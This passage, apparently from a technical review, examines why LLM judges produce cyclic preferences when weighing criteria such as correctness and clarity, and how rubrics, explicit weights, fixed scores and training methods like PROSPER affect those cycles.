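When a judge makes many comparisons in one conversation, each comparison becomes part of the context for the next. In another experiment, seven models saw eight example problems before a neutral question. The share of premium choices rose from 49% to 74% when all eight examples contained cues for pleasure instead of practical ones. Earlier comparisons could affect a judge's later ones in a similar way. Starting a new conversation for each comparison would prevent this.

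### A test that could decide

A decisive test needs answers with known scores on each criterion, chosen so that the rules give different results. An experimenter could write an answer with ten statements, then make a fixed number false and a fixed number confusing without changing its length. An answer with eight true statements and five clear ones would match X, and the same method could produce Y and Z. A second group of answers, with a third criterion such as completeness, could match P, Q and R.

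Tversky designed his gambles to test one rule's prediction. The following sets would separate several rules:

| How the judge decides | X, Y, Z | The same, with X's clarity cut from 5 to 3 | P, Q, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | ranking or ties | ranking or ties | ranking or ties |
| Lexicographic semiorder, correctness first, ignoring gaps of 1 | Z over Y, Y over X, X over Z | same cycle | P over Q, Q over R, R over P |
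| Additive rule that squares gaps | Z over Y, Y over X, X over Z | ranking Z, Y, X | P over Q, Q over R, R over P |
| Majority rule | ties | ties | Q over P, P over R, R over Q |
| One criterion at random | no circular majority | no circular majority | Q over P, P over R, R over Q, each 67% of the time |

For X, Y and Z, the additive rule in the table squares gaps in correctness and multiplies gaps in clarity by 0.75, as in the earlier example. For P, Q and R, it squares every gap. The last row assumes that the judge uses the three criteria equally often. Each row has a different combination of results, though no single column separates all the rules and the direction of a cycle is only a clue.

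The judge should also compare the same answers on correctness alone and on clarity alone. If it cycles on correctness alone, weighing correctness against clarity cannot be the cause. If it cannot tell eight true statements from seven, a cycle among X, Y and Z may come from a limit on what it can detect. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspected such a limit in people who saw unlabelled discs. These comparisons would also check the experimenter's scores, since a false statement might make an answer seem less clear to the judge.

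The experimenter should show each pair in both orders and check that any cycle runs in the same direction in both before combining the results. The judge should also answer each pair repeatedly, because a single round cannot separate a firm cycle from random switching between consistent rankings. With such switching, the rates of the three choices in a cycle add up to at most 2. If the judge makes each choice 90% of the time, the total is 2.7, and 20 independent answers per pair would be enough to show clearly that it exceeds 2. If the judge makes each choice only 75% of the time, the total is 2.25, and similarly clear evidence would take at least 150 answers per pair.

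The repetitions should use different topics and wordings, because running the same prompt with the same random seed produces the same answer. Song and colleagues list ten seeds, but one number appears twice, so they probably had only nine distinct runs. Varying the topic would also show whether a cycle depends on the scores or on something specific to one set of answers.

If no cycles appeared, the experimenter could change the gaps between answers, since a lexicographic semiorder cycles only when its threshold falls between the small gaps and the large one. The experimenter could also adapt the tests that Birnbaum used on people, which can provide evidence against a lexicographic semiorder even when preferences don't cycle.

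None of these five studies ran such a test on judges of written answers, and neither did Xu and colleagues, Brocai and Becker, Gupta and Kumar, or Pokharel and colleagues. Freedman and Toni's design comes closest. Their ratings of low, medium and high are enough to build P, Q and R if the fourth quality is kept the same for all three. But their models read the ratings in the prompt, whereas a judge of written answers has to work out how correct and clear each answer is.

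## Whether giving the judge a rubric removes cycles

A rubric is the usual way to make a judge of written answers more consistent. Evaluators use rubrics in three ways, which affect cycles differently:

- **One overall verdict:** the judge reads the whole rubric and picks the better answer.
- **Separate item verdicts:** the judge decides each item on its own, and nobody combines the results.
- **Combined item verdicts:** the judge decides each item, and then the judge or a program turns the results into an overall winner.

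In the only experiment on overall verdicts, giving the judge a checklist made no clear difference to the number of cycles. In another experiment, separate verdicts on each checklist item cycled less often, but combining them can create cycles even when the verdicts on each item have none.

### One overall verdict

Xu and colleagues tried six prompts on their three closely matched models, again with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. For three of the prompts, GPT-4-Turbo first wrote a checklist for each instruction, usually of two to eight yes/no questions. The judge's prompt included this checklist and explained that an answer was better the more requirements it met, but the judge still gave only an overall verdict. Xu and colleagues counted violations of transitivity as before, both with near-ties as ties and with forced winners:

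| What the prompt added | Verdicts unchanged by order | Violations, near-ties as ties | Violations, near-ties forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 68 | 23 |
| Checklist | 59% | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning | 71% | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning and checklist | 68% | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning and a tie option | 61% | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning, checklist and a tie option | 58% | 193 | 139 |

The drop from 68 to 64 is too small to distinguish from chance. Even if the checklist removed four violations and added none, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. In the other two comparisons, violations rose with the checklist. The rise from 153 to 177 could also be chance, but the rise from 144 to 193 probably is not.

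Xu and colleagues attribute some cycles to the judge's hidden criteria. They think a checklist replaces some of these with explicit criteria, but that an automatically written checklist is too coarse to capture subtle differences. They suggest that reasoning brings out the hidden criteria, which can then conflict with the checklist. This may be right, but the experiment did not measure hidden criteria, and the explanation would fit either a fall or a rise in violations.

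The point about coarseness is convincing even if the judge has no hidden criteria. If a judge only counted the requirements each answer met, every answer would have a fixed score and the judge's preferences could not cycle. But two good answers will often meet the same number of requirements on a short list, and the judge still has to pick one. The checklist therefore doesn't help with many of the closest comparisons, where cycles are most common. It also did not reduce position bias, and in every row at least 90% of violations occurred where the order of the answers had changed a verdict.

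When given a checklist and asked to reason, the judge produced five forced cycles among the 268 instructions where order didn't change any verdict, compared with one among 301 with reasoning alone. These five are the experiment's best candidates for cycles caused by weighing criteria, but they could also be random errors, and the difference between five and one could be due to chance.

The forced counts in the last two rows are not comparable with the others. If a declared tie counts as a preference of exactly 0.5, it remains a tie even when near-ties are counted as preferences. Two ties and one preference then violate transitivity without forming a cycle, as in the coffee-cup example. This could explain the entire rise from 47 to 92, and from 52 to 139. When near-ties counted as ties in every row, adding the tie option to reasoning alone slightly reduced violations, from 153 to 144. The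 experiment therefore does not show that a tie option causes more strict cycles.

Changing how evaluators handle ties can have a much larger effect than adding a checklist. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) recorded a tie whenever Llama 3.1 70B changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped, and found violations of transitivity in 15.22% of sets of answers. When they used the judge's probabilities to settle these cases, the rate fell to 4.40%, with no change to the criteria. Part of the reduction is automatic, because fewer ties leave fewer ways to violate transitivity.

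### A separate verdict on each item

Zhang and colleagues compared one overall verdict with separate verdicts on the same checklists. They generated several answers to each of 100 prompts with Qwen2.5-7B and used Qwen3-14B as the judge. In one version, the judge read the whole checklist and rated on a five-point scale how much better or worse one answer was than the other. In the second version, it rated the answers this way on each checklist item separately. They averaged repeated ratings over both orders of the two answers.

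Zhang and colleagues then measured how often the preferences contained a cycle of any length and how often no answer beat all the others. Both happened less often with separate verdicts, but neither disappeared. Cycles were frequent under both methods when there were many answers, partly because a larger set offers more opportunities for one.

The figures for separate verdicts are averages over checklist items, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Suppose a checklist has five items, and the judge's preferences cycle on each item for 10% of prompts, independently of the other items. The average is 10%, but 41% of prompts have a cycle on at least one item. A lower average therefore does not mean that more prompts are free of cycles. It also does not show how often the preferences would cycle if someone combined the items into an overall verdict.

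The prompt for separate verdicts also did not fully isolate each item. It told the judge to ignore qualities the item did not mention, but its rating scale described the best answer as superior in "balancing all relevant aspects of the instruction". Some of the remaining cycles could therefore come from the judge weighing several qualities against each other.

Which items the rubric includes also matters. When Gupta and Kumar had Llama 3.1 70B judge one criterion at a time, twice as many articles had a cycle on fluency as on coherence. Nearly all the answers were equally fluent, and an item like that may add noise without helping the judge tell the answers apart.

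Splitting a rubric can also make judgments less accurate. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), judges that read a detailed rubric as a whole did better than item-by-item judges on tasks where completeness matters. Judging each item alone can make it harder to notice what an answer has left out.

### How combining verdicts can bring cycles back

A judge's verdicts on individual rubric items can be free of cycles and still produce one when a program combines them. If the judge ranks the earlier options P, Q and R correctly on each of three items, and the program prefers whichever option in a pair wins more items, the result is the majority-rule cycle, which making the judge more accurate on each item would not remove.

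Majority rule cannot produce a cycle, however, if every answer has a fixed yes or no on every item. One answer beats another on an item only by passing where the other fails, so

items A wins − items B wins = items A passes − items B passes.

With a checklist, the answer that passes more items wins. Since each answer's number of passes is fixed, the preferences cannot cycle. If P, Q and R need a score of at least 2 to pass an item, each passes two of the three items, so they tie. The cycle disappears because scores of 2 and 3 both count as a pass.

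This protection depends on judging each answer separately. Zhang and colleagues' judge rated how much better one answer was than the other on each item, and taking the majority of such verdicts can produce a cycle. A judge that sees two answers side by side may also apply a yes/no item inconsistently, passing an answer when the other is poor and failing it when the other is excellent. Checking each answer once, on its own, and keeping the result avoids this.

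### What judges do when nobody gives them a rule

Many rubrics list criteria without explaining how to resolve conflicts between them. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined how judges handle such conflicts. They gave six open-weight models, with reasoning turned off, a list showing which of two answers had done better on each of five pass/fail criteria. The judge could name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, the judge had to call the comparison undetermined. The instructions banned weights, priorities and majority voting.

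All six models were right on every pair without a conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Many of these choices depended on which answer was labeled A. When the researchers swapped the labels, the models chose the same answer both times in 577 cases in total, and it was always the answer that had won more criteria.

These judges therefore sometimes fell back on majority rule even though the instructions forbade it, but that does not show that their preferences would cycle. With pass/fail criteria, majority rule gives the same result as counting passes, so none of the 577 choices could have been part of a cycle of majority-rule choices. A test with graded criteria, such as the scores of P, Q and R, would show whether the judges were counting wins or adding up scores.

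Models followed the rule much better when they could reason. Three models in reasoning mode broke it in two of 9,720 judgments on such lists. GPT-6.1-sol, a more capable reasoning model, read the answers themselves and never broke the rule in 400 judgments of conflicting pairs. When the instructions left the trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption behind its choice. The output format changed along with the instructions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference. Pan and colleagues did not test whether the model made the same trade-offs across pairs, which determines whether its choices form a cycle.

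Their strict rule cannot cycle, but it can appear to violate transitivity if evaluators record "undetermined" as a tie. Suppose the first answer passes two items, the second passes only one of those two, and the third passes only an item that the other two fail. The first answer beats the second, while the third conflicts with both. If evaluators count both conflicts as ties, the result looks like the coffee-cup pattern, although the judge applied the rule correctly.

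### Whether judges follow their rubrics

A rubric can prevent cycles only if the judge bases its verdicts on it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined whether judges do this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The judge compared each model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It then considered how much each criterion mattered for the question and gave an overall verdict. The researchers tried to predict the overall verdicts from those on the five criteria, both with a weighted sum and with a more flexible formula that included squares and products.

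On average, about 55% of the variation in overall verdicts remained unexplained. The share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71% with reasoning and 87–90% without. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not apply the rubric as instructed.

The unexplained share probably overstates how far the judges departed from the rubric. They were instructed to choose weights to suit each question. A judge that gave the most weight to correctness in mathematics and to style in poetry would be following its instructions, but one formula could not predict its verdicts well. Software also failed to extract some verdicts, which were recorded as ties. This affected 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts, depending on the set-up. Extraction failures cannot be the whole explanation, because they affected at most about 5% of QwQ-32B's verdicts, and its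 unexplained share was still 52% to 60%.

The judges also had trouble distinguishing the criteria. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93, so five criteria carried little more information than one. Trade-offs cause cycles only when criteria conflict, and criteria this strongly correlated would rarely conflict. When the researchers asked about one criterion at a time, the scores changed dramatically but the ranking of models stayed much the same. A judge's score on one criterion can therefore depend on which other criteria are in the prompt.

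None of this shows how often the judges would cycle. A cycle involves answers to the same question, so changing the weights from one question to another does not cause one. Weights that change between pairs of answers to the same question could cause a cycle, but the experiment could not detect such changes because the judge compared each answer only with the baseline.

The overall results looked far more orderly once the researchers converted them to Elo ratings, which give each model a single number based on its wins and losses. The five criteria then explained 99.8% of the differences between models. The ratings hide the judges' inconsistency mainly because each one averages verdicts on hundreds of questions. Feuer and colleagues instead argue that Elo hides it by forcing the results to be transitive. But the models were compared only with a single baseline, so there were no cycles among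 them to hide. Elo ratings could hide real cycles in a tournament where every model faces every other.

### Which features of a rubric researchers have tested

Xu and colleagues tested how adding a checklist affects cycles, and Zhang and colleagues tested how splitting a checklist into separate items affects them. Neither group tested whether the number, wording, order or stated priority of the items affects cycles. Other researchers have measured how some of these features affect scores or verdicts, but not cycles.

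Checklists varied in length in both experiments, but the researchers did not compare cycle rates for short and long ones. The effect of length probably depends on how the judge uses the items. If the judge counts how many yes/no items each answer satisfies, a longer checklist would produce fewer ties, which could reduce cycles. If it instead compares answers item by item and follows majority rule, going from two items to three makes strict cycles possible.

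*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports that changing the numbers attached to a rubric's levels affected every judge's scores to some extent, even when the descriptions stayed the same. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites research in which judges often kept their verdict after researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer wording made judges agree more with each other but not with people. Greater agreement among judges does not guarantee fewer cycles, because judges that all applied majority rule to P, Q and R would agree perfectly and all have the same cycle.

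Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that the order of criteria in a prompt shifts a judge's scores. Changing the order of the possible scores also changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. These judges scored one answer at a time, so their recorded scores could not cycle. A fixed order would give every answer the same kind of bias, which cannot create a cycle by itself. But if the order changed for each comparison, an answer's score could change too, making cycles possible.

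Pan and colleagues showed that reasoning models can follow a rule that forbids trade-offs, but did not test a ranked list of criteria. Such a list could prevent cycles if the second criterion decides only exact ties on the first, but could cause them if it also decides near-ties. For example, a rubric that uses clarity to decide between answers that are "about equally correct" describes a lexicographic semiorder, so a judge could follow it perfectly and still cycle.

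## Whether explicit weights remove cycles

Explicit weights prevent cycles when a program applies them to fixed scores. Cycles can still occur when the program applies the weights to side-by-side comparisons, or when the weights are only an instruction in the judge's prompt.

### Why a weighted sum of fixed scores cannot cycle

Suppose a judge scores each answer alone on every criterion, and a program stores the scores. The program gives each criterion a weight w and computes a total for each answer:

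S(A) = w₁s₁(A) + … + wₙsₙ(A).

It prefers A to B if S(A) > S(B). Around any three answers, the differences cancel:

[S(A) − S(B)] + [S(B) − S(C)] + [S(C) − S(A)] = 0.

A cycle would need all three brackets to be positive, but three positive numbers cannot add up to zero. The same argument applies to longer cycles. The proof does not require accurate scores or sensible weights, so even a judge that scored answers at random could not cycle once the program had stored its scores.

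With a weight of w on correctness and 1 on clarity, the totals for the earlier answers X, Y and Z are 8w + 5, 7w + 7 and 6w + 9. Moving from X to Y, or from Y to Z, changes the total by 2 − w. The ranking is therefore Z, Y, X if w is below 2, and X, Y, Z if w is above 2. If w is 2, all three answers tie at 21. No weight puts Y alone in first place, because Y is halfway between X and Z on both criteria.

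The weights can also differ from one prompt to the next, as they do in a training method called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). A judge scores each answer on each checklist item, and another model chooses the weights for that prompt. RLCF gives each answer a single total, so preferences based on those totals cannot cycle, although Zhang and colleagues write that combining the scores in this way can lead to intransitivity.

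### Weighting margins instead of scores

A judge that sees two answers together can report a margin on each criterion, meaning how much better one answer is than the other. Zhang and colleagues' own judge rated each criterion from 0 to 4, with 2 meaning equal quality. Subtracting 2 turns these ratings into margins from −2 to +2. The scale has no grade above "much better", so it caps large differences.

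Suppose a judge reports the differences among X, Y and Z correctly up to that cap, and a program gives correctness a weight of 1.5 and clarity a weight of 1:

| Comparison | Correctness margin | Clarity margin | Weighted total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y against X | −1 | +2 | +0.5 | Y |
| Z against Y | −1 | +2 | +0.5 | Z |
| Z against X | −2 | +2 (capped from +4) | −1 | X |

The preferences cycle even though the weights never changed and the judge made no errors. This happens for any correctness weight between 1 and 2. Without the cap, Z would beat X by 1 and the ranking would be Z, Y, X. The cap makes the difference functions non-linear, which is the source of the cycle according to Tversky's theorem on additive difference rules.

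Weighted margins cannot form a cycle if they are differences between fixed scores. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that such scores exist exactly when the margins around every loop add up to zero. The cancellation shown above proves one direction. For the other, any option can serve as a reference with a score of 0, and every other option's score is the sum of the margins along a path from the reference. If all loops sum to zero, every path to an option gives it the same score, and the margin between any two options equals the difference between their scores.

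The capped margins fail this test, since 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. Margins can fail it without forming a cycle. With a correctness weight of 3, X beats Y by 1, Y beats Z by 1, and X beats Z by 4. These margins are not differences between fixed scores, but they still give the ranking X, Y, Z.

A program could instead find the scores whose differences come closest to the margins, and rank the answers by those scores. This always removes the cycle, but it can produce the wrong ranking. For the capped margins in the table, the best-fitting scores by least squares are 1/6 for X, 0 for Y and −1/6 for Z. They rank X first and Z last, the reverse of the ranking the same weights would give without the cap.

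### Whether models' margins behave like score differences

Ford and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Each model read a description of a person's preferences. In separate questions, it then had to state the most the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another offer. If a person would pay up to $300 for one room and $250 for another, and both have the same listed price, the second answer should be $50.

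No model's answers fitted a single set of values. The researchers first tested whether the margins around a loop of three offers sum to zero, by comparing the direct margin between two offers with the sum of the two margins through a third. Depending on the model, the two figures differed by more than sampling error in 6% to 69% of 96 comparisons. The researchers then compared margins with the prices the models gave for single items, and these disagreed in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons.

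Disagreements about the size of a margin seldom changed which offer came out ahead. In the test of loops, the direct and indirect margins clearly favoured different offers in only seven of 576 comparisons (about 1%) across the six models. Any strict cycle supported by clear margins would be among those seven, so such cycles were rare. Switching between questions about margins and questions about single-item prices changed the choice more often, with 19 clear reversals in 288 comparisons (nearly 7%).

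The experiment concerned prices and used one wording for each kind of question. Tversky chose his gambles to provoke cycles, but Ford and colleagues did not choose their offers that way. Dollars also give a model a common unit, and grades for clarity or correctness have no such unit. A program that weights a judge's margins therefore needs to check whether those margins add up.

### How fixed scores can stop being fixed

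Pairwise scoring, in which the judge sees two answers together and scores each, falls between scoring answers separately and naming the better one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested all three methods in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Because the judge scores both answers again for each pair, an answer's score can change between pairs, so the verdicts can cycle even though each one compares two numbers.

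Storing one score per answer prevents this, but it does not make the scores more accurate. With a correctness weight of 1.5, the true totals for X, Y and Z are 17, 17.5 and 18. Suppose random error with a standard deviation of 1 affects each total. If the judge rescores the answers for every pair, it produces a cycle 20% of the time and the correct ranking 31% of the time. If it scores each answer only once, it never produces a cycle but gets the ranking right just 34% of the time, so wrong rankings replace most of the cycles.

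A judge model also gives a probability to each possible score, and some ways of comparing these probabilities can cycle. Suppose a judge scores three answers separately from 1 to 9 and spreads its probability equally over three scores for each:

- Answer A gets 2, 4 or 9.
- Answer B gets 1, 6 or 8.
- Answer C gets 3, 5 or 7.

If a program draws a score for each of two answers, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested a method that prefers the answer more likely to win such a draw, so it would cycle here. Another method they tested compares the lowest scores, the middle scores and the highest scores in turn, which amounts to majority rule and gives the same cycle.

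Averages avoid the problem because each answer's average score is a fixed number. In this example all three averages are 5, so the answers tie. Averages were also no less accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of judges. With GPT-4o as the judge, choosing the answer with the higher average matched human preferences on 88.0% of pairs, compared with 87.8% for choosing the answer more likely to win a draw.

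Treating near-ties as ties can also remove the consistency that a weighted sum provides. If X, Y and Z total 17, 17.5 and 18, and a program ignores differences of less than 0.75, X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but Z beats X. As with the cups of coffee, this violates transitivity without forming a cycle. If the program then breaks ties by correctness, X beats Y and Y beats Z, but Z still beats X, which forms a cycle. Rounding each total before comparing is safer because each answer still has one number. Ties can then be broken safely if the tie-breaker also ranks the answers by a fixed score.

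### Weights in a prompt and weights in code

When a program applies the weights, anyone can check that it used them. A prompt such as "correctness counts one and a half times as much as clarity" leaves the arithmetic to the judge. The judge might ignore the weights, apply them in only some comparisons, or multiply margins that are not additive. In the last case, the judge's preferences could still cycle even if it followed the instruction exactly, as the capped margins show.

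Evidence on rubrics gives some reason to doubt that judges will follow explicit weights reliably. Pan and colleagues found that models without reasoning often broke a rule against trading off criteria, while models with reasoning almost always followed it. Numerical weights may be harder to follow than such a rule, since the judge also has to put a number on each difference. When asking for overall verdicts, Zhang and colleagues told the judge to consider the importance of each checklist item "if specified", but they did not compare prompts with and without stated weights.

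An experimenter could use X, Y and Z for a simple test of whether a judge follows stated weights, giving correctness a weight of 1.5 in some prompts and 2.5 in others. A judge that used the weights properly would rank the answers Z, Y, X at 1.5 and X, Y, Z at 2.5. If the ranking stayed the same, the judge would not be using the weights as intended, even if it never produced a cycle.

### Whether scoring answers separately is less accurate

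Scoring answers separately would be a poor way to avoid cycles if it made the judge much less accurate. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the methods on pairs for which people had already chosen the better answer. The table shows the percentage of pairs each judge got right, counting a tie as half right. The figures average over the probabilities the judge gave to its possible outputs, and use whichever prompt worked better, with or without reasoning:

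| Judge | RewardBench, scored separately | RewardBench, named the better answer | MT-Bench, scored separately | MT-Bench, named the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 90.5 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 | 74.2 | 81.5 | 80.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 73.5 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2 | 69.7 | 81.6 | 75.4 |

GPT-4o, the strongest judge, did better when it saw both answers, while the three smaller models did better when they scored each answer alone. The researchers suggest that comparing two answers takes a more capable model. If so, pairwise judging may have a larger advantage with the leading models of late 2026, which are far stronger than GPT-4o, but these results cannot confirm that. The judges scored overall quality, so the study did not test a weighted sum of separate criteria.

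Whole-number scores put separate scoring at a disadvantage because rounding can discard differences the judge detected. On a nine-point scale, taking the most likely score produced ties on 17% of RewardBench pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama 3.1 8B. The average score was still right on 72% and 69% of those tied pairs, respectively.

Pairwise judging can also magnify differences that should not matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each of four judges preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The rewritten answer beat the other in about 35% of cases under pairwise judging, but in only 9% when the judges scored the answers separately. The rewriting may have improved some answers, so not every reversal was necessarily a mistake.

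A second test used answers that all met the same formatting instructions. The judges had to consider only those instructions, so the right verdict was a tie. They gave equal scores 85% to 93% of the time when scoring each answer separately, but declared ties in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons. Part of this gap may come from the seven-point scale, which hides small differences whether or not they matter. But a judge that uses an assertive tone to decide between nearly equal answers, and ignores tone when one answer is clearly better, is following a lexicographic semiorder. Tone could then produce a cycle even though nobody listed it as a criterion.

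The two methods also often disagree about the same answers. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues found that scores on a five-point scale conflicted with pairwise verdicts on 23% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 28% for GPT-4o. These conflicts included pairs that were tied under only one method. The researchers then asked for scores out of 100 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. In one example, the judge gave a 62% probability to a score of 3 and 38% to a score of 4, so the average was 3.38 instead of 3. Together, the two changes cut conflicts to 15% for Llama and 23% for GPT-4o. Switching to separate scores to remove cycles therefore changes many verdicts that were never part of a cycle.

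Pairwise verdicts can be intransitive even on a single criterion, so they are not always suitable for weighting. Three judges compared answers separately on factuality, coherence and helpfulness. When verdicts that changed with the order of the answers were counted as ties, 17% to 20% of sets of three answers violated transitivity. Combining the judges' probabilities from both orders reduced this to 5% to 8%.

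Another option is to use pairwise verdicts to estimate a fixed score for each answer. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this with several judges at once in *Who can we trust?*. They extend the Bradley–Terry model so that the probability of judge k preferring A to B depends on (s(A) − s(B))/σₖ, where s is an answer's score. All judges share the same scores, but a less reliable judge has a larger σ, so its verdicts depend less on differences in quality. The model estimates the scores and reliabilities together without human labels. Judges whose verdicts contained fewer cycles tended to be estimated as more reliable.

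A program could estimate such scores separately for each criterion and then add them with explicit weights. The final ranking would have no cycles, and the judge would still see answers side by side. However, Bradley–Terry scores are further apart on criteria where judges agree consistently, so those criteria would influence the ranking more than their stated weights suggest. Fitting scores can also hide a systematic distortion in the comparisons, as the capped margins showed.

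### What a single total hides

A weighted sum always produces a ranking, even when the reasons on each side are strong and nearly balanced. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that this can misrepresent what people value. They use "internal pluralism" to mean that one person can hold several priorities, each with its own authority, and may have no settled way of trading them off. Their example is a person choosing whether a runaway trolley should spare that person's mother or a thousand strangers.

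Their model keeps the evidence for each option separate. Let s⁺ be the weighted evidence for A over B, and s⁻ the weighted evidence for B over A. The person's state then depends on two quantities:

- **The total evidence, s⁺ + s⁻.** If this is below a threshold, the person is indifferent.
- **The difference, s⁺ − s⁻.** If this is small compared with the total, the person is conflicted. Otherwise, the person prefers the option with more evidence.

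A weighted sum keeps only the difference between the evidence for each answer, not the amount of evidence. With a correctness weight of 2, X and Z tie because each has 4 points of evidence in its favour, but two identical answers also tie, with no evidence on either side. At a weight of 1.5, the weighted sum puts Z ahead of X by 4 to 3, although the difference is only a seventh of the total evidence. In one set of simulations, Flanigan and Si treated any difference below a quarter of the total as conflict. By that standard, X and Z would be in conflict, and so would both pairs of neighbours.

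Flanigan and Si found evidence of such conflict when they reviewed 20 interviews from an earlier study in which people decided who should receive a kidney. Eighteen participants showed signs of indecision, such as arguing back and forth or saying the choice was difficult. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

To estimate the harm done by forcing an answer, the researchers simulated people with five priorities who, when undecided, chose at random, followed their most important relevant priority, or picked the option most like themselves. The weights a program learned from these choices were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights had much smaller errors on average, losing between 0.5% and 2.6% of the value at stake, although the worst single decision lost between 17% and 39%. Letting the simulated people say they were undecided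 helped the program learn the weights faster, but real people might report their indecision less reliably.

Scoring each answer separately cannot capture some priorities. Suppose two people each want a share of two identical goods, and an egalitarian has to decide who gets the first one. The right choice depends on who gets the second. Flanigan and Si note that priorities of this kind can produce cyclic comparisons. A program that scored each option separately would remove such a cycle by ignoring the priority that caused it.

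The argument is about people, and a judge model's uncertainty about correctness and clarity does not have the same moral authority as theirs. The argument still matters if the judge stands in for users who would feel the conflict, or if developers have never agreed on the trade-off. In those cases, a weight of 1.5 looks measured, although somebody chose it.

A judge can record conflict between criteria without accepting cycles. In Flanigan and Si's model, if the scores and weights are fixed, every clear preference agrees with the weighted sum, so clear preferences cannot form a cycle. A program could therefore rank the answers and flag the pairs where the evidence is nearly balanced. Evaluators would have to avoid treating the flagged pairs as ties to be broken by another rule.

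### Training against the worst criterion

Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing weights. Their training method, PROSPER, is meant to produce a language model that does as well as possible on its weakest checklist item. PROSPER also judges the model against an opponent that searches for answers that beat the model's, so training does not depend on a ranking of answers.

For a model π, an opponent π′ and a prompt, PROSPER maximises

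min over items k and opponents π′ of [Pₖ(π beats π′) + β · KL(π′, reference)].

Pₖ is how strongly the judge prefers the model's answers on item k. KL measures how far the opponent's answers depart from those of the model before training (the reference model). The penalty β keeps the opponent from searching for extreme answers that would make every model look bad.

Two simplifications make this practical. First, the penalty gives an exact formula for the best opponent, which produces the reference model's answers but favours those that beat the model being trained, so a program can reweight a sample of reference answers instead of training a second model. Second, the opponent always does best by putting all its weight on one item rather than spreading it over several, so the program only has to find the item with the lowest value for each prompt. It then updates the model to favour answers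 that do well on that item.

The worst-criterion rule can rank models in a way that no weighted sum can. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to give X, Y or Z, and only wins and ties count, with a tie worth half a win. A model that always gives X scores 83% on correctness and 17% on clarity, and one that always gives Z scores the reverse. A model that always gives Y scores 50% on both. The worst-criterion rule ranks Y above both X and Z, while a weighted sum never puts Y alone in first place. A model that gives X half the time and Z half the time does as well as Y.

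Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using Qwen3-14B as the judge. On new prompts, that judge preferred the 7B model trained with PROSPER to the original model about three-quarters of the time, and to one trained with RLCF about two-thirds of the time. Since PROSPER had trained on the same judge's verdicts, the results with a different judge, GPT-5 mini, are more informative:

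| 7B model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER with one overall verdict | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER with a fixed opponent | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER clearly beat RLCF, but this does not show that fixed weights were the problem, because RLCF's judge scored answers separately while PROSPER's compared them in pairs. The researchers did not test a version that compared answers in pairs on each item and combined the results with fixed weights, which would have isolated the effect of focusing on the worst item.

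The version with one overall verdict provides a partial check, because it had no separate items to choose from. At 7B, it matched the full method on AlpacaEval, and the main evidence that separate items helped is its lower score on Arena-Hard. But Zhang and colleagues also used Arena-Hard to decide how much of the training data to keep, which may have favoured the full method there. The 3B results are more convincing, as the full method beat the one-verdict version by 35.8 to 24.7 on AlpacaEval and by 26.0 to 22.9 on Arena-Hard.

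But both models did slightly worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The 7B model fell from 71.2 to 69.5 and the 3B model from 59.7 to 58.8. Judging every item separately took about 50 hours on 16 high-end processors for each of the two rounds of training, compared with about two hours to generate the answers.

Focusing on the worst item also involves a judgment about importance. PROSPER does not distinguish between a minor formatting requirement and factual accuracy, so either can determine the training signal for a prompt just as easily. RLCF's weights were meant to make that distinction. Errors in the judge's verdicts add to the problem, since the item that looks worst may only have received a low rating by chance. PROSPER estimated each item's value from just two answers by the model and two by the reference model.
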